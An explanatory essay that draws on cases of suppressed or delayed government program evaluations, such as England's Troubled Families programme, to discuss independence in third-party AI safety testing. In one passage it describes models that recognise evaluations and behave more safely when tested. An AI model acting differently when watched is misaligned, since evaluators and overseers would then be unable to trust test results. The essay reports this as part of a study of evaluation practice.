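# What suppressed and ignored program evaluations teach about keeping AI safety evaluations independent

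## What these evaluations are and how a finding can be lost

Program evaluation is the systematic study of whether a public program does what its designers intended. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 defines it as an assessment that uses "systematic data collection and analysis" to judge how effective and efficient a program, policy or organization is, and the White House (2025) still relied on that definition in guidance to federal agencies. Governments pay for these studies, but some have kept unwelcome findings from the public, and others have published them and carried on as before. AI companies are now in a similar position, because outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities while the companies keep much of the control over what happens to the results.

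Agencies also track their programs' progress toward preset goals on an ongoing basis, which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls performance measurement. The program's own managers usually do this tracking. An evaluation is a separate study of how well the program works. Experts from outside the program, who may work in the same agency, often conduct evaluations, but program managers conduct some themselves. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central manual for British departments, lists three main types. A process evaluation looks at how staff delivered the program, an impact evaluation at what difference it made, and a value-for-money evaluation at whether the benefits justified the cost.

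Impact evaluations cause the most trouble for sponsors. They compare what happened with what would have happened without the program, which nobody can observe, so the evaluator has to estimate it. The best-known way is to assign people at random to the program or a comparison group. The UK Data Service's *What is impact evaluation and why do we need it?* explains that, with enough people, the two groups start out alike and would have responded to the program in the same way. Evaluators used this design in Britain's health-led employment trials, which tested job support for people whose health made it hard to enter work. The design can still give a misleading result, for instance if one group gets more help from another scheme.

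### Null results

An imaginary program gives unemployed people a personal coach. The minister has promised that coaching will raise the share of people in work after a year by five percentage points. Evaluators randomly assign half of 10,000 people to coaching and the rest to a comparison group. A year later, 41 percent of the coached group and 40 percent of the comparison group have jobs.

The estimated effect is one point. With groups of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval, the usual allowance for chance, runs from about −0.9 to +2.9 points. That range includes zero, so the evaluators report a null result, meaning they detected no effect.

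A null result does not prove that the program does nothing. If the trial had enrolled only 1,000 people, the same one-point gap would have had an interval from roughly −5 to +7, and the minister's claim of five points could still have been true. With 10,000 people, that claim is almost certainly false. Honest critics and embarrassed sponsors both ask about sample size first, and their objection is valid if the trial was too small to rule out the claimed effect.

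The coaching program has staff, contractors, a budget and a minister who announced it. Under the *Magenta Book*, departments need evidence of effectiveness for spending reviews, which set their budgets, and for questions from auditors and parliamentary committees. An evaluation may inform a decision to stop a program and spend the money elsewhere. Without the trial, the department could have told reviewers, auditors and committees that 41 percent of participants found work, which sounds fine until it is set against the comparison group's result.

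### What an AI safety evaluation tests

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI model, its safeguards or its developer's practices for dangerous abilities or behavior. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy research center at Georgetown University, separates tests of what a model can produce from tests of what people can do with it. In a test of the first kind, an evaluator might ask a chatbot for the steps of a risky virology experiment and check the answer. The second kind includes uplift studies, in which some testers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, a design close to that of the coaching trial but with a chatbot in place of the coach.

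*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes the work more fully. The institute's staff tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they affected users (by manipulating their beliefs, for example), whether they could act without supervision, and how well their safeguards held. The cheapest method was a large set of questions, with a second AI model grading the answers against experts' marking guides. For cyber skills, testers gave the model software tools and asked it to find a "flag" hidden on a target computer. In red-teaming, experts spent hours probing a model for dangerous abilities and gaps in its safeguards. Uplift studies took too long to run in every area.

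These tests measure proxies. To assess whether a model could help with a biological attack, testers record planning time or the accuracy of answers, since they don't stage a real attack. CSET warns against reading too much into either measure. Results can also mislead when a model can tell a test from real use, because it may behave more safely in the test. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab that evaluates models, describes this problem as "evaluation awareness."

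The minister also fears a null result, while a developer welcomes one because it means the testers found no dangerous ability. A weak study of coaching tends to miss real benefits, which hurts the program, but a weak test of a model tends to miss real dangers, which lets the developer truthfully report that outsiders looked and found nothing.

Developers do much of this testing themselves, but they also bring in third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the program under study. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three kinds of outside work: independent tests in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try a model on real tasks from their field. Government institutes also test models and can draw on knowledge of national-security threats. Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster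 NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's science and independence. In 2024, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an outside test to certify any system as safe.

### From commissioning to decision

Quite a few people can stop or change the coaching result between the first idea of a study and a decision about the program.

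The department that runs the program is also the sponsor, meaning it pays for the study. It can decline to commission one, or it can order a process evaluation that covers how coaches spend their time but not whether coaching works. Either way, nobody has to hide a finding on that question, because none exists. This is probably the easiest way to avoid bad news. AI developers have the same option. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety testing depends on companies choosing to work with third-party evaluators.

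If the department does order an impact evaluation, the next arguments are about its design. The *Magenta Book* recommends that the policy team formally own the evaluation and sit on the steering group that advises on methods. There is a decent case for this, since evaluators who ignore the policy team may answer questions that no decision maker has. But the same team can press for 1,000 participants instead of 10,000, or for a survey of how satisfied people felt, and either choice would weaken a null result before anyone had collected data. Writing as acting head of the White House budget office, Vought (2020) advised US agencies in *Phase 4 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* to let trained evaluators approve the design. In AI testing, the time available can determine the design. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2024 that a round of automated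 tests took one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that the most thorough tests took several weeks. A developer who hands over a model ten days before launch in effect limits evaluators to the automated tests.

The evaluators then need data. The department holds the employment records, and local offices have to help enroll people and keep track of them. The *Magenta Book* acknowledges that an evaluation's success often depends on the cooperation of the organizations that deliver the program, which may also have the most to lose. An AI evaluator needs time with the right version of the model and sometimes access to its internal workings. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need this internal access now that models can recognize tests. Apollo would benefit from that access, but the argument is sound, because if a model may be behaving well only because it has noticed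 the test, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

Someone then has to write up the one-point gap. Editorial control is the right to decide the report's wording and conclusions. A redaction right is narrower and lets a sponsor or company remove material before release. In a British evaluation, the steering group advises on how to interpret the evidence, and over three rounds of comments the wording can drift from "no detectable effect" toward "early signs of promise". Vought describes a way to make such disagreements public. Qualified evaluators approve the text, and anyone who thinks they ignored an objection may write a statement of difference, which the agency posts with the report.

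A finished report still needs someone to release it. In Britain that takes ministerial clearance and help from the press office, with a limit of 12 weeks from agreement on the final text. A withheld finding is complete, but nobody has released it. A delayed finding comes out too late for the decision it bears on. If the finance ministry settles the coaching budget in November and the report appears in December, the public gets its number and the program gets its money. (Critics made this sort of complaint about Troubled Families, an English program for households with several problems at once.)

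Suppression means withholding or delaying a finding because it is unwelcome, rather than for reasons of quality, privacy or security. Outsiders seldom see the motive, but they can check whether a restriction was set before the results were known. Vought's guidance to agencies calls for the release of "favorable, null, and unfavorable findings", accepts that national security may require agencies to hold back some details, and asks evaluators to document such limits at the outset. A restriction that predates the results can't be a reaction to them. Some AI arrangements leave the decision about what to restrict until the results are in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, considers an "exit clause" that would let a developer prevent publication. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but they could then block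 the findings that outsiders most need.

A finding can also be lost after it is released. The department's press notice truthfully announces that 41 percent of participants found work, but a reader who never hears the comparison figure of 40 percent will think the program succeeded. A finding is reframed when it is published with a description that changes what readers take from it. The minister's advisers add that the trial was too small to prove anything. That would be right for a trial of 1,000 people, but it is a poor argument for one of 10,000. If the advisers' argument prevails, the finding is discounted, meaning it gets less weight than its quality warrants. AI developers can easily reframe findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that third-party results reach the public mostly through the developers' own system cards, the documents that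 companies publish with a new model, and often with little detail.

Finally, someone has to decide what to do about the finding. A finding is shelved when people accept it as valid but no decision follows. This happens if the minister accepts the study but never puts the program's future on an agenda, so funding continues by default. A minister who looks at the one-point estimate and openly decides that even a small chance of a benefit is worth the money has not shelved the finding. In AI, the developer usually makes the decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

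It is hard to say how often companies shelve findings from AI evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, they could find no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly or without saying who had pointed them out, so the share they ignored may be lower than 86 percent. But with so few responses documented this way, an outsider usually can't tell a shelved finding from one that led to a repair.

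### Four parts of independence

The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Evaluators of Federal Programs* notes that people define "independent" differently. It distinguishes an independent evaluation, which is free of anyone's policy preferences, from an independent evaluator, who sits outside the organization that carries out the policy. To trace what happens to a finding, it is more useful to ask who pays the evaluator, who grants access, who controls the text, and who can dismiss the evaluator. The firm that ran the coaching trial is an independent evaluator in the sense that it sits outside the department, but the department pays it, supplies its data, clears its report and awards the next contract.

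The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, addresses several of these points. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on what they find, and disclose the nature of their access, and that AI companies not own or govern them. A rule against dismissal is harder to write, because a company can get rid of an evaluator without firing them, by not inviting them back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critique of the Forum's standards, imagines an evaluator who worries that anything short of a glowing report will mean no job offer and no invitation to return.

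An evaluator can be strong on one of the four and weak on another. METR, a group that tests AI models, produced a Frontier Risk Report using nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR could publish without the companies' approval. However, each company gave access voluntarily and could refuse it the next time. METR's control over the text was also not quite complete, since the published version leaves out some supporting context and does not mark every omission.

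## Theories of why sponsors hide findings and what silence tells a reader

A sponsor that controls access or text can suppress a finding, but it needs a reason to. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Donald Campbell traced one reason to the promises officials make before a program begins. Politicians sell a reform as if it were certain to work. Most reforms achieve less, because social problems are hard to change by the usual means, so an official who asks for an honest measurement will often regret it. Campbell thought most administrators sensibly stuck to evaluations whose results they could control, especially when they had to publish them. Because "there is safety under the cloak of ignorance," as he put it, vague data and missing comparison groups suited these officials.

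### Trapped administrators and sham evaluations

Campbell called officials in this position "trapped" and contrasted them with "experimental" administrators, who campaign on the seriousness of a problem and treat any one program as a first attempt at it. An experimental minister would say that unemployment is a serious problem and that the government will try coaching for five years, then switch to another policy if coaching brings no significant improvement. A null result would do this minister little harm.

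This is politically difficult, because a minister who admits that coaching may fail has to compete for money with colleagues who promise success. Campbell accepted that public apathy and corruption might permanently rule out the experimental approach. His essay gives a plausible motive for suppressing results, but he had little evidence on how often officials do it and relied on recurring anecdotes about administrators who tried to squelch unwanted findings.

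Campbell saw a second danger for officials. The records that show whether a program works can also show whether its managers are efficient and honest. He expected managers to sabotage any measurement system that threatened them in this way, so he proposed a moratorium on research that judges individual administrators, one that would still let evaluators compare policies. That is a concession, since the public has a fair interest in knowing which managers are bad at their jobs.

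Edward Suchman, in *Evaluative Research*, a textbook from 1967, dealt with administrators' resistance to evaluation and listed six ways to abuse it:

- Eyewash: the sponsor picks out only the parts of a weak program that look good.
- Whitewash: the sponsor covers up a failure by avoiding any objective appraisal.
- Submarine: opponents use an evaluation to sink a program regardless of its worth.
- Posture: the sponsor goes through the motions of research to appear scientific.
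- Postponement: officials claim to need more facts so that they can put off acting.
- Substitution: the sponsor draws attention away from a failed part of the program to a less relevant part that it can defend.

Hardly any of these require anyone to hide a finished report. Most prevent a damaging report from being produced or draw attention to a different one. The submarine shows that a program's enemies also have motives, so an evaluation with bad news may deserve suspicion too.

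The evaluation theorist Daniel Stufflebeam later separated two kinds of study that Suchman's list does not clearly distinguish. As *Research Project Evaluation* summarizes the distinction, public-relations studies are done only to gather material for a good impression, while politically controlled studies are done to find the truth, but their sponsors improperly restrict who sees the findings. A rule that forces publication helps only with politically controlled studies, because the sponsors of public-relations studies already want to publish.

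### Evaluation as a political act

Campbell hoped that better political habits would make room for honest evaluation, but the sociologist Carol Weiss thought politics was part of evaluation. In a 1973 article that Brouselle (2026) quotes at length in *Foundations of Evaluation for Planetary Health*, Weiss argued that programs come out of political bargains and continue to have supporters and opponents. An evaluator's report then competes with everything else that influences political decisions. Weiss also argued that evaluation is itself political, because choosing to study one program treats it as questionable and leaves others unchallenged. If Weiss was right, an independent evaluator with full control of the text can still serve a sponsor's interests, since the sponsor chose what to evaluate.

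People in the field usually sort the use of findings into three kinds, a scheme that comes largely from Weiss. Instrumental use means reading a study and acting on it, as a minister would by closing the coaching program. Conceptual use is slower. The findings change how people understand a problem, and that affects later decisions, perhaps about other programs. Carrie Conaway, who has spent a career connecting research with education policy, writes that educators tend to assume instrumental use is the norm, but that conceptual use is probably far more common. Symbolic use means commissioning or citing a study for appearances or to support a position already taken.

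In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 speech to the American Evaluation Association, Weiss explained why evaluation findings so rarely shape decisions directly. Evaluators had pictured a "benevolent despot" who would act on their results, but large programs seldom have one. Staff in different offices take small steps that each close off some options, until the steps add up to a decision nobody remembers making. This makes it hard to tell when a finding has been shelved, because there may never have been a meeting where someone could have raised it.

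Weiss still believed that evaluation had considerable influence through what she called "enlightenment", the gradual spread of ideas from research into policy debate. Part of her evidence was that decision makers said research ideas influenced them. That evidence is weaker than it looks because, as she pointed out in the same speech, officials gain from appearing to respect the facts. They commission studies and call in experts because good decision makers are supposed to.

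Weiss had also tested officials' openness to unwelcome findings more directly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, a set of notes from a class she visited, describes a 1970s survey in which her team cut 50 mental health studies down to two-page summaries and showed them to officials, administrators of mental health facilities and researchers. The team asked how likely they would be to rely on each study if the issue came up. Findings that challenged agency policy got higher ratings for usefulness, though Weiss had expected people to prefer findings that matched their beliefs. But the question was hypothetical, so respondents risked nothing by answering it, and according to the 1987 speech, decision makers are interested in evaluation particularly when their own program isn't at stake.

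One study rarely changes the program it examines, but Weiss's account of who uses findings suggests why a sponsor would still hide it. The main users tend to be people higher up, people at other sites, and people thinking of starting something similar. Interest groups pick out findings that help their case, and once a newspaper reports a study, everyone else in the field knows about it and will ask about it. The sponsor worries more that a rival will read the report out in a committee than that the minister will read it and close the program.

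Symbolic use also makes a study's existence public, because a minister who wants to look rigorous announces the evaluation when the program launches.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

Economists approached hidden findings by asking what a reader should conclude when a seller or a company says nothing. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately concluded that everyone discloses everything if disclosure is truthful and free and readers think clearly.

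Suppose every program has a study that gives it a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. Each sponsor sees its program's score and chooses whether to publish it. Sponsors want readers to think as well of their programs as possible, and they can stay silent but can't lie.

If readers took silence to mean an average program, they would assume a score of 1/2, and every sponsor with a higher score would publish. The unpublished scores would then all be below 1/2 and average 1/4, so readers would lower their guess to 1/4. A sponsor with a score of 0.4, who preferred silence when readers assumed 1/2, would now do better by publishing. Once everyone above 1/4 had published, the average unpublished score would fall to 1/8. This would continue until readers assumed, correctly, that any sponsor who stayed silent had a score of zero, the worst possible result. Economists call this process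 unraveling.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon developed this explanation in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). When a manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether the manager has bad news or no forecast, so managers with good news disclose it and managers with bad news stay silent.

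### Working Dye's case

The scores still lie between 0 and 1, but now suppose that a study exists only with probability p. A sponsor without a study has nothing to publish, but it can't prove that no study exists. If a sponsor has a study, it publishes the score when it is above some cutoff t and hides it otherwise.

The cutoff has to equal the average score that readers infer from silence, because a sponsor publishes only when its score is higher than that. If readers assumed a silent sponsor had scored 0.3, a sponsor with 0.31 would publish and one with 0.29 wouldn't.

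Silence can arise in two ways. With probability 1 − p there is no study, and such programs average 1/2. With probability pt there is a study with a score below t, and those programs average t/2. The average over all silent programs is therefore

((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / ((1 − p) + pt)

Setting this equal to t and multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

In the quadratic formula, the expression under the square root simplifies to 1 − p, and the positive solution is

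t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If p = 0.75, then 75 of every 100 programs have studies. The formula gives t = 1/3, so 25 of the 75 sponsors hide their results and 50 publish. Readers see 50 silent programs. The 25 with no study average 1/2 and the 25 with a hidden study average 1/6, so the silent programs together average 1/3, which equals t as it should.

| Chance that a study exists (p) | Cutoff (t) | Share of silent programs that are hiding a study |
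|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | nobody stays silent |

As studies become more common, sponsors hide a smaller share of them, but readers have more reason to suspect a sponsor that reports nothing. Even when 96 percent of programs have a study, sponsors can still hide the worst sixth of the results, because readers can't tell those programs from the 4 percent that have no study.

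Readers in this model are right on average, but their rating of 1/3 helps the 25 sponsors with bad results, whose programs truly average 1/6, and hurts the 25 sponsors without a study, whose programs average 1/2. An honest department that never ran an evaluation therefore has its own reason to want a reliable list of who has studied what.

Now suppose readers learn that a particular study exists, perhaps from a register, a public list of evaluations made before anyone knows the results. For that program p is 1, so readers can no longer explain silence by assuming there was no study. A sponsor with a score of 0.3 used to do better by staying silent, because readers rated silent programs at 1/3. Silence would now place it among known studies with scores below 1/3, which average 1/6, so it publishes, and the unraveling starts again. This works even if readers know only that a result exists.

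Campbell cited unemployment and cost-of-living figures as statistics that governments published even when the numbers embarrassed them, perhaps because everybody knows such figures exist and a missing one would be news. It is usually harder to notice when an AI company withholds a result. If a developer publishes no result on whether its new model can help with a biological attack, outsiders may not know whether the company skipped the test or disliked the answer. A list of the tests the company had started would help them tell, even if it included no results.

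Knowing which studies exist doesn't help with studies that nobody commissioned. Dye assumes that chance decides whether there is a study, whereas Campbell argues that officials avoid evaluations they expect to go badly. If they do, the lack of a study is also a bad sign, and programs without one probably deserve a rating below 1/2.

### Where the assumptions fail

Unraveling depends on truthful disclosure, rational readers and free publication, even when everyone knows that a study exists.

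The assumption of truthfulness holds up fairly well if it means only that sponsors don't report false findings. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) argues that managers can make verifiable announcements because they learn about their firms from reading and drafting budgets. Other people can check a budget, just as they can check an evaluation report, and the report's authors may complain if a sponsor changes a number. Weiss told the MIT class that even lobbyists avoid misinforming politicians, because they would lose their credibility.

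But even when sponsors don't lie, unraveling fails if published numbers don't mean what readers think they mean, and often they don't. Campbell gave trapped administrators some mock advice on how to make a program look good. He told them to collect testimonials, which are warmest when participants give their names and speak directly to someone who will keep having power over their lives. For a training program, he told them to compare people who finished the course with people who never turned up or soon dropped out. Those who finish tend to be more determined and have more stable families, so the program looks good even if it is worthless.

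Campbell's main example was a severe crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, which Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered after a record number of traffic deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. His figures were correct and he used no trickery, but governors tend to crack down after exceptionally bad years, which are usually followed by more ordinary ones whatever the police do. Campbell, who studied the case with the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, thought the crackdown had done some good but that at least part of the drop would have happened without it.

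A sponsor with a flattering number, like the coaching department's 41 percent, can publish it instead of staying silent. Knowing about the trial helps readers here too, because they can ask for the comparison group's figure.

The assumption about readers is weaker. Unraveling requires people to notice that something is missing and think less of the program because of it. Weiss described most policy actors as busy and indifferent, with reports a low priority, and the notes from her MIT class put reading time in the US Congress at about ten and a half minutes a day. People with so little time to read are unlikely to look for a report that was never published.

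A small change to the worked case shows that a public list of studies does less to prevent hiding when some readers ignore it. Suppose every study exists and everyone can find that out, but a share q of readers ignore silence and go on assuming a score of 1/2. The remaining readers infer t/2, as before. If the sponsor cares about the average opinion, the cutoff satisfies t = q/2 + (1 − q)t/2, which gives t = q/(1 + q). When half of readers are inattentive, sponsors hide the bottom third of results, the same share as at p = 0.75 with perfectly rational readers. When a fifth are inattentive, sponsors hide the bottom sixth.

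Some readers do behave roughly as Grossman and Milgrom assumed. Weiss found that legislators expect interest groups to exaggerate and discount their claims accordingly. But those legislators were discounting claims they had heard, and it is harder to discount a claim that nobody has made. Rivals, journalists, auditors and legislators' staff are the people most likely to notice a missing report, and they can then tell everyone else. The disclosure models probably describe a program with alert opponents much better than one that nobody is watching.

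Publishing can also hurt a sponsor in ways that don't depend on the score, apart from the embarrassment of a bad result, which the model already counts as the low rating that follows. Suppose everyone knows that the study exists, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing any score leaves the sponsor worse off by the equivalent of 0.1. A sponsor whose score is at the cutoff for publishing, t, gets t − 0.1 by publishing and t/2, the average hidden score, by staying silent. These are equal when t is 0.2, so the bottom fifth of results will stay hidden even if readers are rational.

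Sponsors sometimes have legitimate reasons to withhold findings. Dye called information "proprietary" if releasing it could change a firm's future earnings, and a developer's test results might reveal something useful to competitors. A report on how to get dangerous biological advice out of a chatbot could help an attacker. Disclosure can also harm the official who decides on it, as in Campbell's second danger, that the data will show how badly someone ran the program. But most of these harms come from a study's details. Announcing that a study has begun, what question it addresses and when it should finish usually does little harm. Readers would then know to expect results, so the sponsor could no longer stay silent, as in Dye's case, and let them assume there were none.

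## Case histories of evaluations withheld or delayed by their sponsors

Announcing a study in advance makes it harder for a sponsor to explain why it hasn't published the results, but the sponsor can still say that the study isn't finished. The British government said this when journalists asked about its evaluation of the Troubled Families program in England. In the United States, the White House drug office kept advertising to teenagers while a study of its advertisements went unpublished. Everyone concerned knew that both studies existed, so the later disputes were about when the work was finished and who was delaying it.

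### Troubled Families and the 99 percent

After riots in parts of England in August 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron promised to "turn around" the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. The Troubled Families program aimed to reduce crime, antisocial behavior, truancy and unemployment. Its budget was £448 million, according to *The Troubled Families programme (England)*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Bate, 2017). Councils usually gave each family a single key worker to deal with all its problems and all the agencies involved.

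The figure of 120,000 families came from an older survey that counted those with at least five of seven disadvantages, such as poor housing or a mother with mental health problems. Crime, antisocial behavior and truancy weren't among the seven, according to the National Audit Office's 2016 update, *The Troubled Families programme*. The Department for Communities and Local Government still divided the total among 152 councils and expected each to find its share.

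The department paid councils partly by results. It estimated that intensive help cost about £10,000 per family and offered up to £4,000 of that. It paid for only five families in every six because it assumed existing programs would have turned around the sixth. Councils got £3,200 of the £4,000 up front in the first year, and £1,600 by the third. They could claim the rest when an adult left benefits for continuous employment, or most of it if the children were attending school, youth offending had fallen by a third and antisocial behavior had fallen by 60 percent. The crime and behavior measures covered six months, and councils didn't have to show that any improvement lasted.

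By May 2015 councils had claimed success for 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 99 percent, and 132 of the 152 councils reported 100 percent. That is hard to believe of families who had nine serious problems each on average. The rate was so high partly because it was measured against a target of 117,910 families, and councils could work with more families than that. The department encouraged this in case some families failed, but it didn't collect figures on the extra families or the failures. A council with a target of 1,000 could have worked with 1,300, succeeded with 1,000 and reported 100 percent.

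The other problem, which also affects the coaching department's 41 percent, is that some of these adults would have found work and some of the teenagers would have stopped offending without a key worker.

In March 2015 the department also announced that the program had saved taxpayers £1.2 billion. Officials had taken the average saving in seven councils, £11,200 per family, and multiplied it by the 105,671 families helped so far. The National Audit Office noted in June that this estimate did not subtract the program's cost or any savings that would have happened anyway.

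### What the evaluators found

The department had hired a consortium led by the research firm Ecorys to evaluate the program in six strands, including interviews, a family survey and a cost savings calculator. The most important strand was the impact study by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR). *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Bewley, George and colleagues, 2016) linked records from 56 councils on about a quarter of the participating families to national data on benefits, employment, schooling and offending, and compared the families with a group outside the program.

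Evaluators of the Troubled Families programme couldn't find consistent evidence of "any significant or systematic impact" on employment, benefits, school attendance or child welfare 12 to 18 months after families joined. Foster (2016) reported in *I did not ask DCLG to sit on critical Troubled Families report* that 45 percent were still claiming out-of-work benefits after 18 months, almost the same as among families who got no special help.

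NIESR's *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme* sets out the weaknesses in the data. Some councils sent poor or incomplete records, and the researchers assumed that anyone they couldn't match to employment records had no job. They may also have measured some outcomes too early. But employment programs that work tend to have some effect in the short term, and the researchers didn't find even a modest fall in benefit claims.

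*Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Purdon and Bryson, 2016), by a second team, used survey interviews with 495 families instead of council records. It also found no significant effect on employment, school attendance or antisocial behavior, although families in the program were more likely to say that their worst problems were behind them. A survey of that size could easily miss a modest effect, but the finding is still useful support because faults in the council records can't explain it.

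None of this contradicts the councils' claims, which counted families whose lives had improved for any reason.

### The department's defense

The dates matter here, because each side's story depends on them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Auditors report that the department expects first findings in early 2014 |
| October–November 2014 | Councils supply the data for NIESR's study |
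| March 2015 | The department publishes the £1.2 billion savings estimate |
| June 2015 | Auditors report that the department plans to publish the evaluation in late 2015 |
| Late summer 2015 | The department starts to receive NIESR's interim findings |
| August 8, 2016 | BBC Newsnight reports on a leaked copy |
| End of August 2016 | NIESR finishes its report |
| October 4, 2016 | Ecorys finishes the synthesis of all the strands |
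| October 5, 2016 | Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asks for the reports |
| October 17, 2016 | The department publishes them at about 6 p.m. |
| October 19, 2016 | The committee questions officials |

Newsnight, a current affairs program, claimed that the government had held the final report since autumn 2015. A civil service source told the program that a positive report would already have been published. The department replied that "there is not yet a final report". The leaked copy reportedly had much the same results as the version published in October.

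Meg Hillier, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, complained in the House of Commons that six reports totaling 800 pages had arrived less than two days before the hearing (Hansard, *Points of Order Debate*, 2016). At the hearing, she asked the department's top civil servant, Melanie Dawes, who had been suppressing them. Dawes said that nobody had, and argued that the department had waited for the synthesis because it was important to see the evaluation as a whole (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016).

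That explains about five weeks, from the end of August to October 4. It doesn't explain why a report planned for late 2015 was still unfinished the following August. For those months Dawes had a different explanation, which was that NIESR's interim analysis had serious data problems. Officials challenged it and brought in Anna Vignoles, a Cambridge academic, to check both the data and the conclusions. Vignoles advised against saying that the program had no impact, which is a fair caution about a null result. (Dawes and the program's former head, Louise Casey, didn't quite agree on what NIESR had done wrong. Dawes told the committee that the researchers had left out three councils' data, and Casey that they had included three councils' flawed data.)

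Hillier was a little unfair too in counting two and a half years of delay from early 2014, because the councils didn't supply the data for the impact study until that autumn. The delay to the study's finding is better measured from late 2015, which makes it most of a year.

The weakest part of the defense is the principle of publishing everything together, because the department hadn't applied it to favorable results. The savings calculator was one of the six strands, and the £1.2 billion estimate based on it came out 19 months before the impact study. Officials released that figure, which was extrapolated from seven councils with no comparison group, and then spent about a year questioning a study that covered 56 councils and had a comparison group. They may have had innocent reasons, since the calculator was also a working tool for councils and the department had published an early description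 of the families too. But a sponsor that checks unfavorable findings much more closely than favorable ones will delay them even if everyone involved is sincere.

The Treasury announced in June 2013 that the program would expand to 400,000 more families, before any findings were due. The second phase began in April 2015, and by March 2016 the government had confirmed £720 million for its last four years. The impact study came out seven months later.

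The Public Accounts Committee's *Troubled families*, dated December 20, 2016, called the delay "unacceptable" and criticized the department's "delays and obfuscation". The committee also found the department "evasive" about its reasons, according to The MJ's *PAC government overstated troubled families effectiveness*. These criticisms concern the department's openness and don't allege that anyone ordered suppression. The dates support a similar conclusion. The department delayed the finding until after a decision it bore on, and officials had an obvious motive, but they also had a real technical dispute to settle.

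### Casey's complaint about the researchers

Louise Casey had left the program before the dispute over the data. She told the committee that she accepted NIESR's finding and hadn't asked anyone to withhold it, but she objected to how the researchers had presented it. She said they had gone to the press without waiting for the rest of the evaluation and had "quite deliberately" left out the caveats, so the public heard that the whole program was useless. In her view, nobody disputed that more than 116,000 families now had fewer problems.

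NIESR said the press coverage followed the publication of the full set of reports. The researchers didn't give anyone time to digest them, but the department had chosen to release hundreds of pages on a Monday evening before a Wednesday hearing, and journalists were bound to start with the impact study.

The charge about caveats looks weak. According to Foster, Jonathan Portes, one of the study's authors, replied on Twitter that NIESR's press release had "simply reproduced" an executive summary that the department had signed off. In its online statement, NIESR also mentioned the missing data and the possibility that it was too early to judge, and explained what attributing an outcome to the program meant. Casey may have meant interviews rather than the written statements.

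A better reason to question the researchers' neutrality was that in March 2015, well before the study was finished, Portes had written of the official success figures, "I doubt the North Korean Statistical Office would have the cheek." He was right that the figures weren't credible. But an evaluator who publicly mocks the sponsor's numbers during a study makes it easy for the sponsor to dismiss the results as prejudice. Purdon and Bryson had separately reached a similar result, which made the findings harder to dismiss.

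### The US anti-drug advertisements

Congress started paying for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign in 1998 and had provided more than $1.4 billion by 2006, according to GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) ran the campaign. Its advertisements urged people aged 9 to 18 to avoid drugs, especially marijuana, and encouraged parents to talk to their children and keep track of them. Congress wanted to know whether the campaign worked, so ONDCP arranged for the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), a federal research agency, to commission an evaluation. NIDA paid the research firm Westat $42.7 million for it.

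The advertisements ran nationwide, so Westat couldn't randomly assign some teenagers to miss them. It interviewed the same young people and their parents up to four times between November 1999 and June 2004, asked which advertisements they remembered, and compared those who had seen many with those who had seen few. Teenagers who see a lot of advertisements may differ in other ways, for instance by watching more television, so Westat compared people with similar families, viewing habits and willingness to take risks. This is weaker than random assignment because researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.

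Most of the young people remembered the advertisements and generally liked them, but Westat found no sign that seeing more of them made anyone less likely to start using marijuana or more likely to quit. Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes the final report's statement that "the data do not support claims of favorable Campaign influence" on young people's beliefs about the drug. In one period, and among some groups such as girls, those who had seen more advertisements were more likely to start using marijuana. They also tended to think that more of their peers used it, which may be why. Westat looked at nine subgroups and several periods, so a few bad results could turn up by chance, and the lack of any benefit is the more secure finding.

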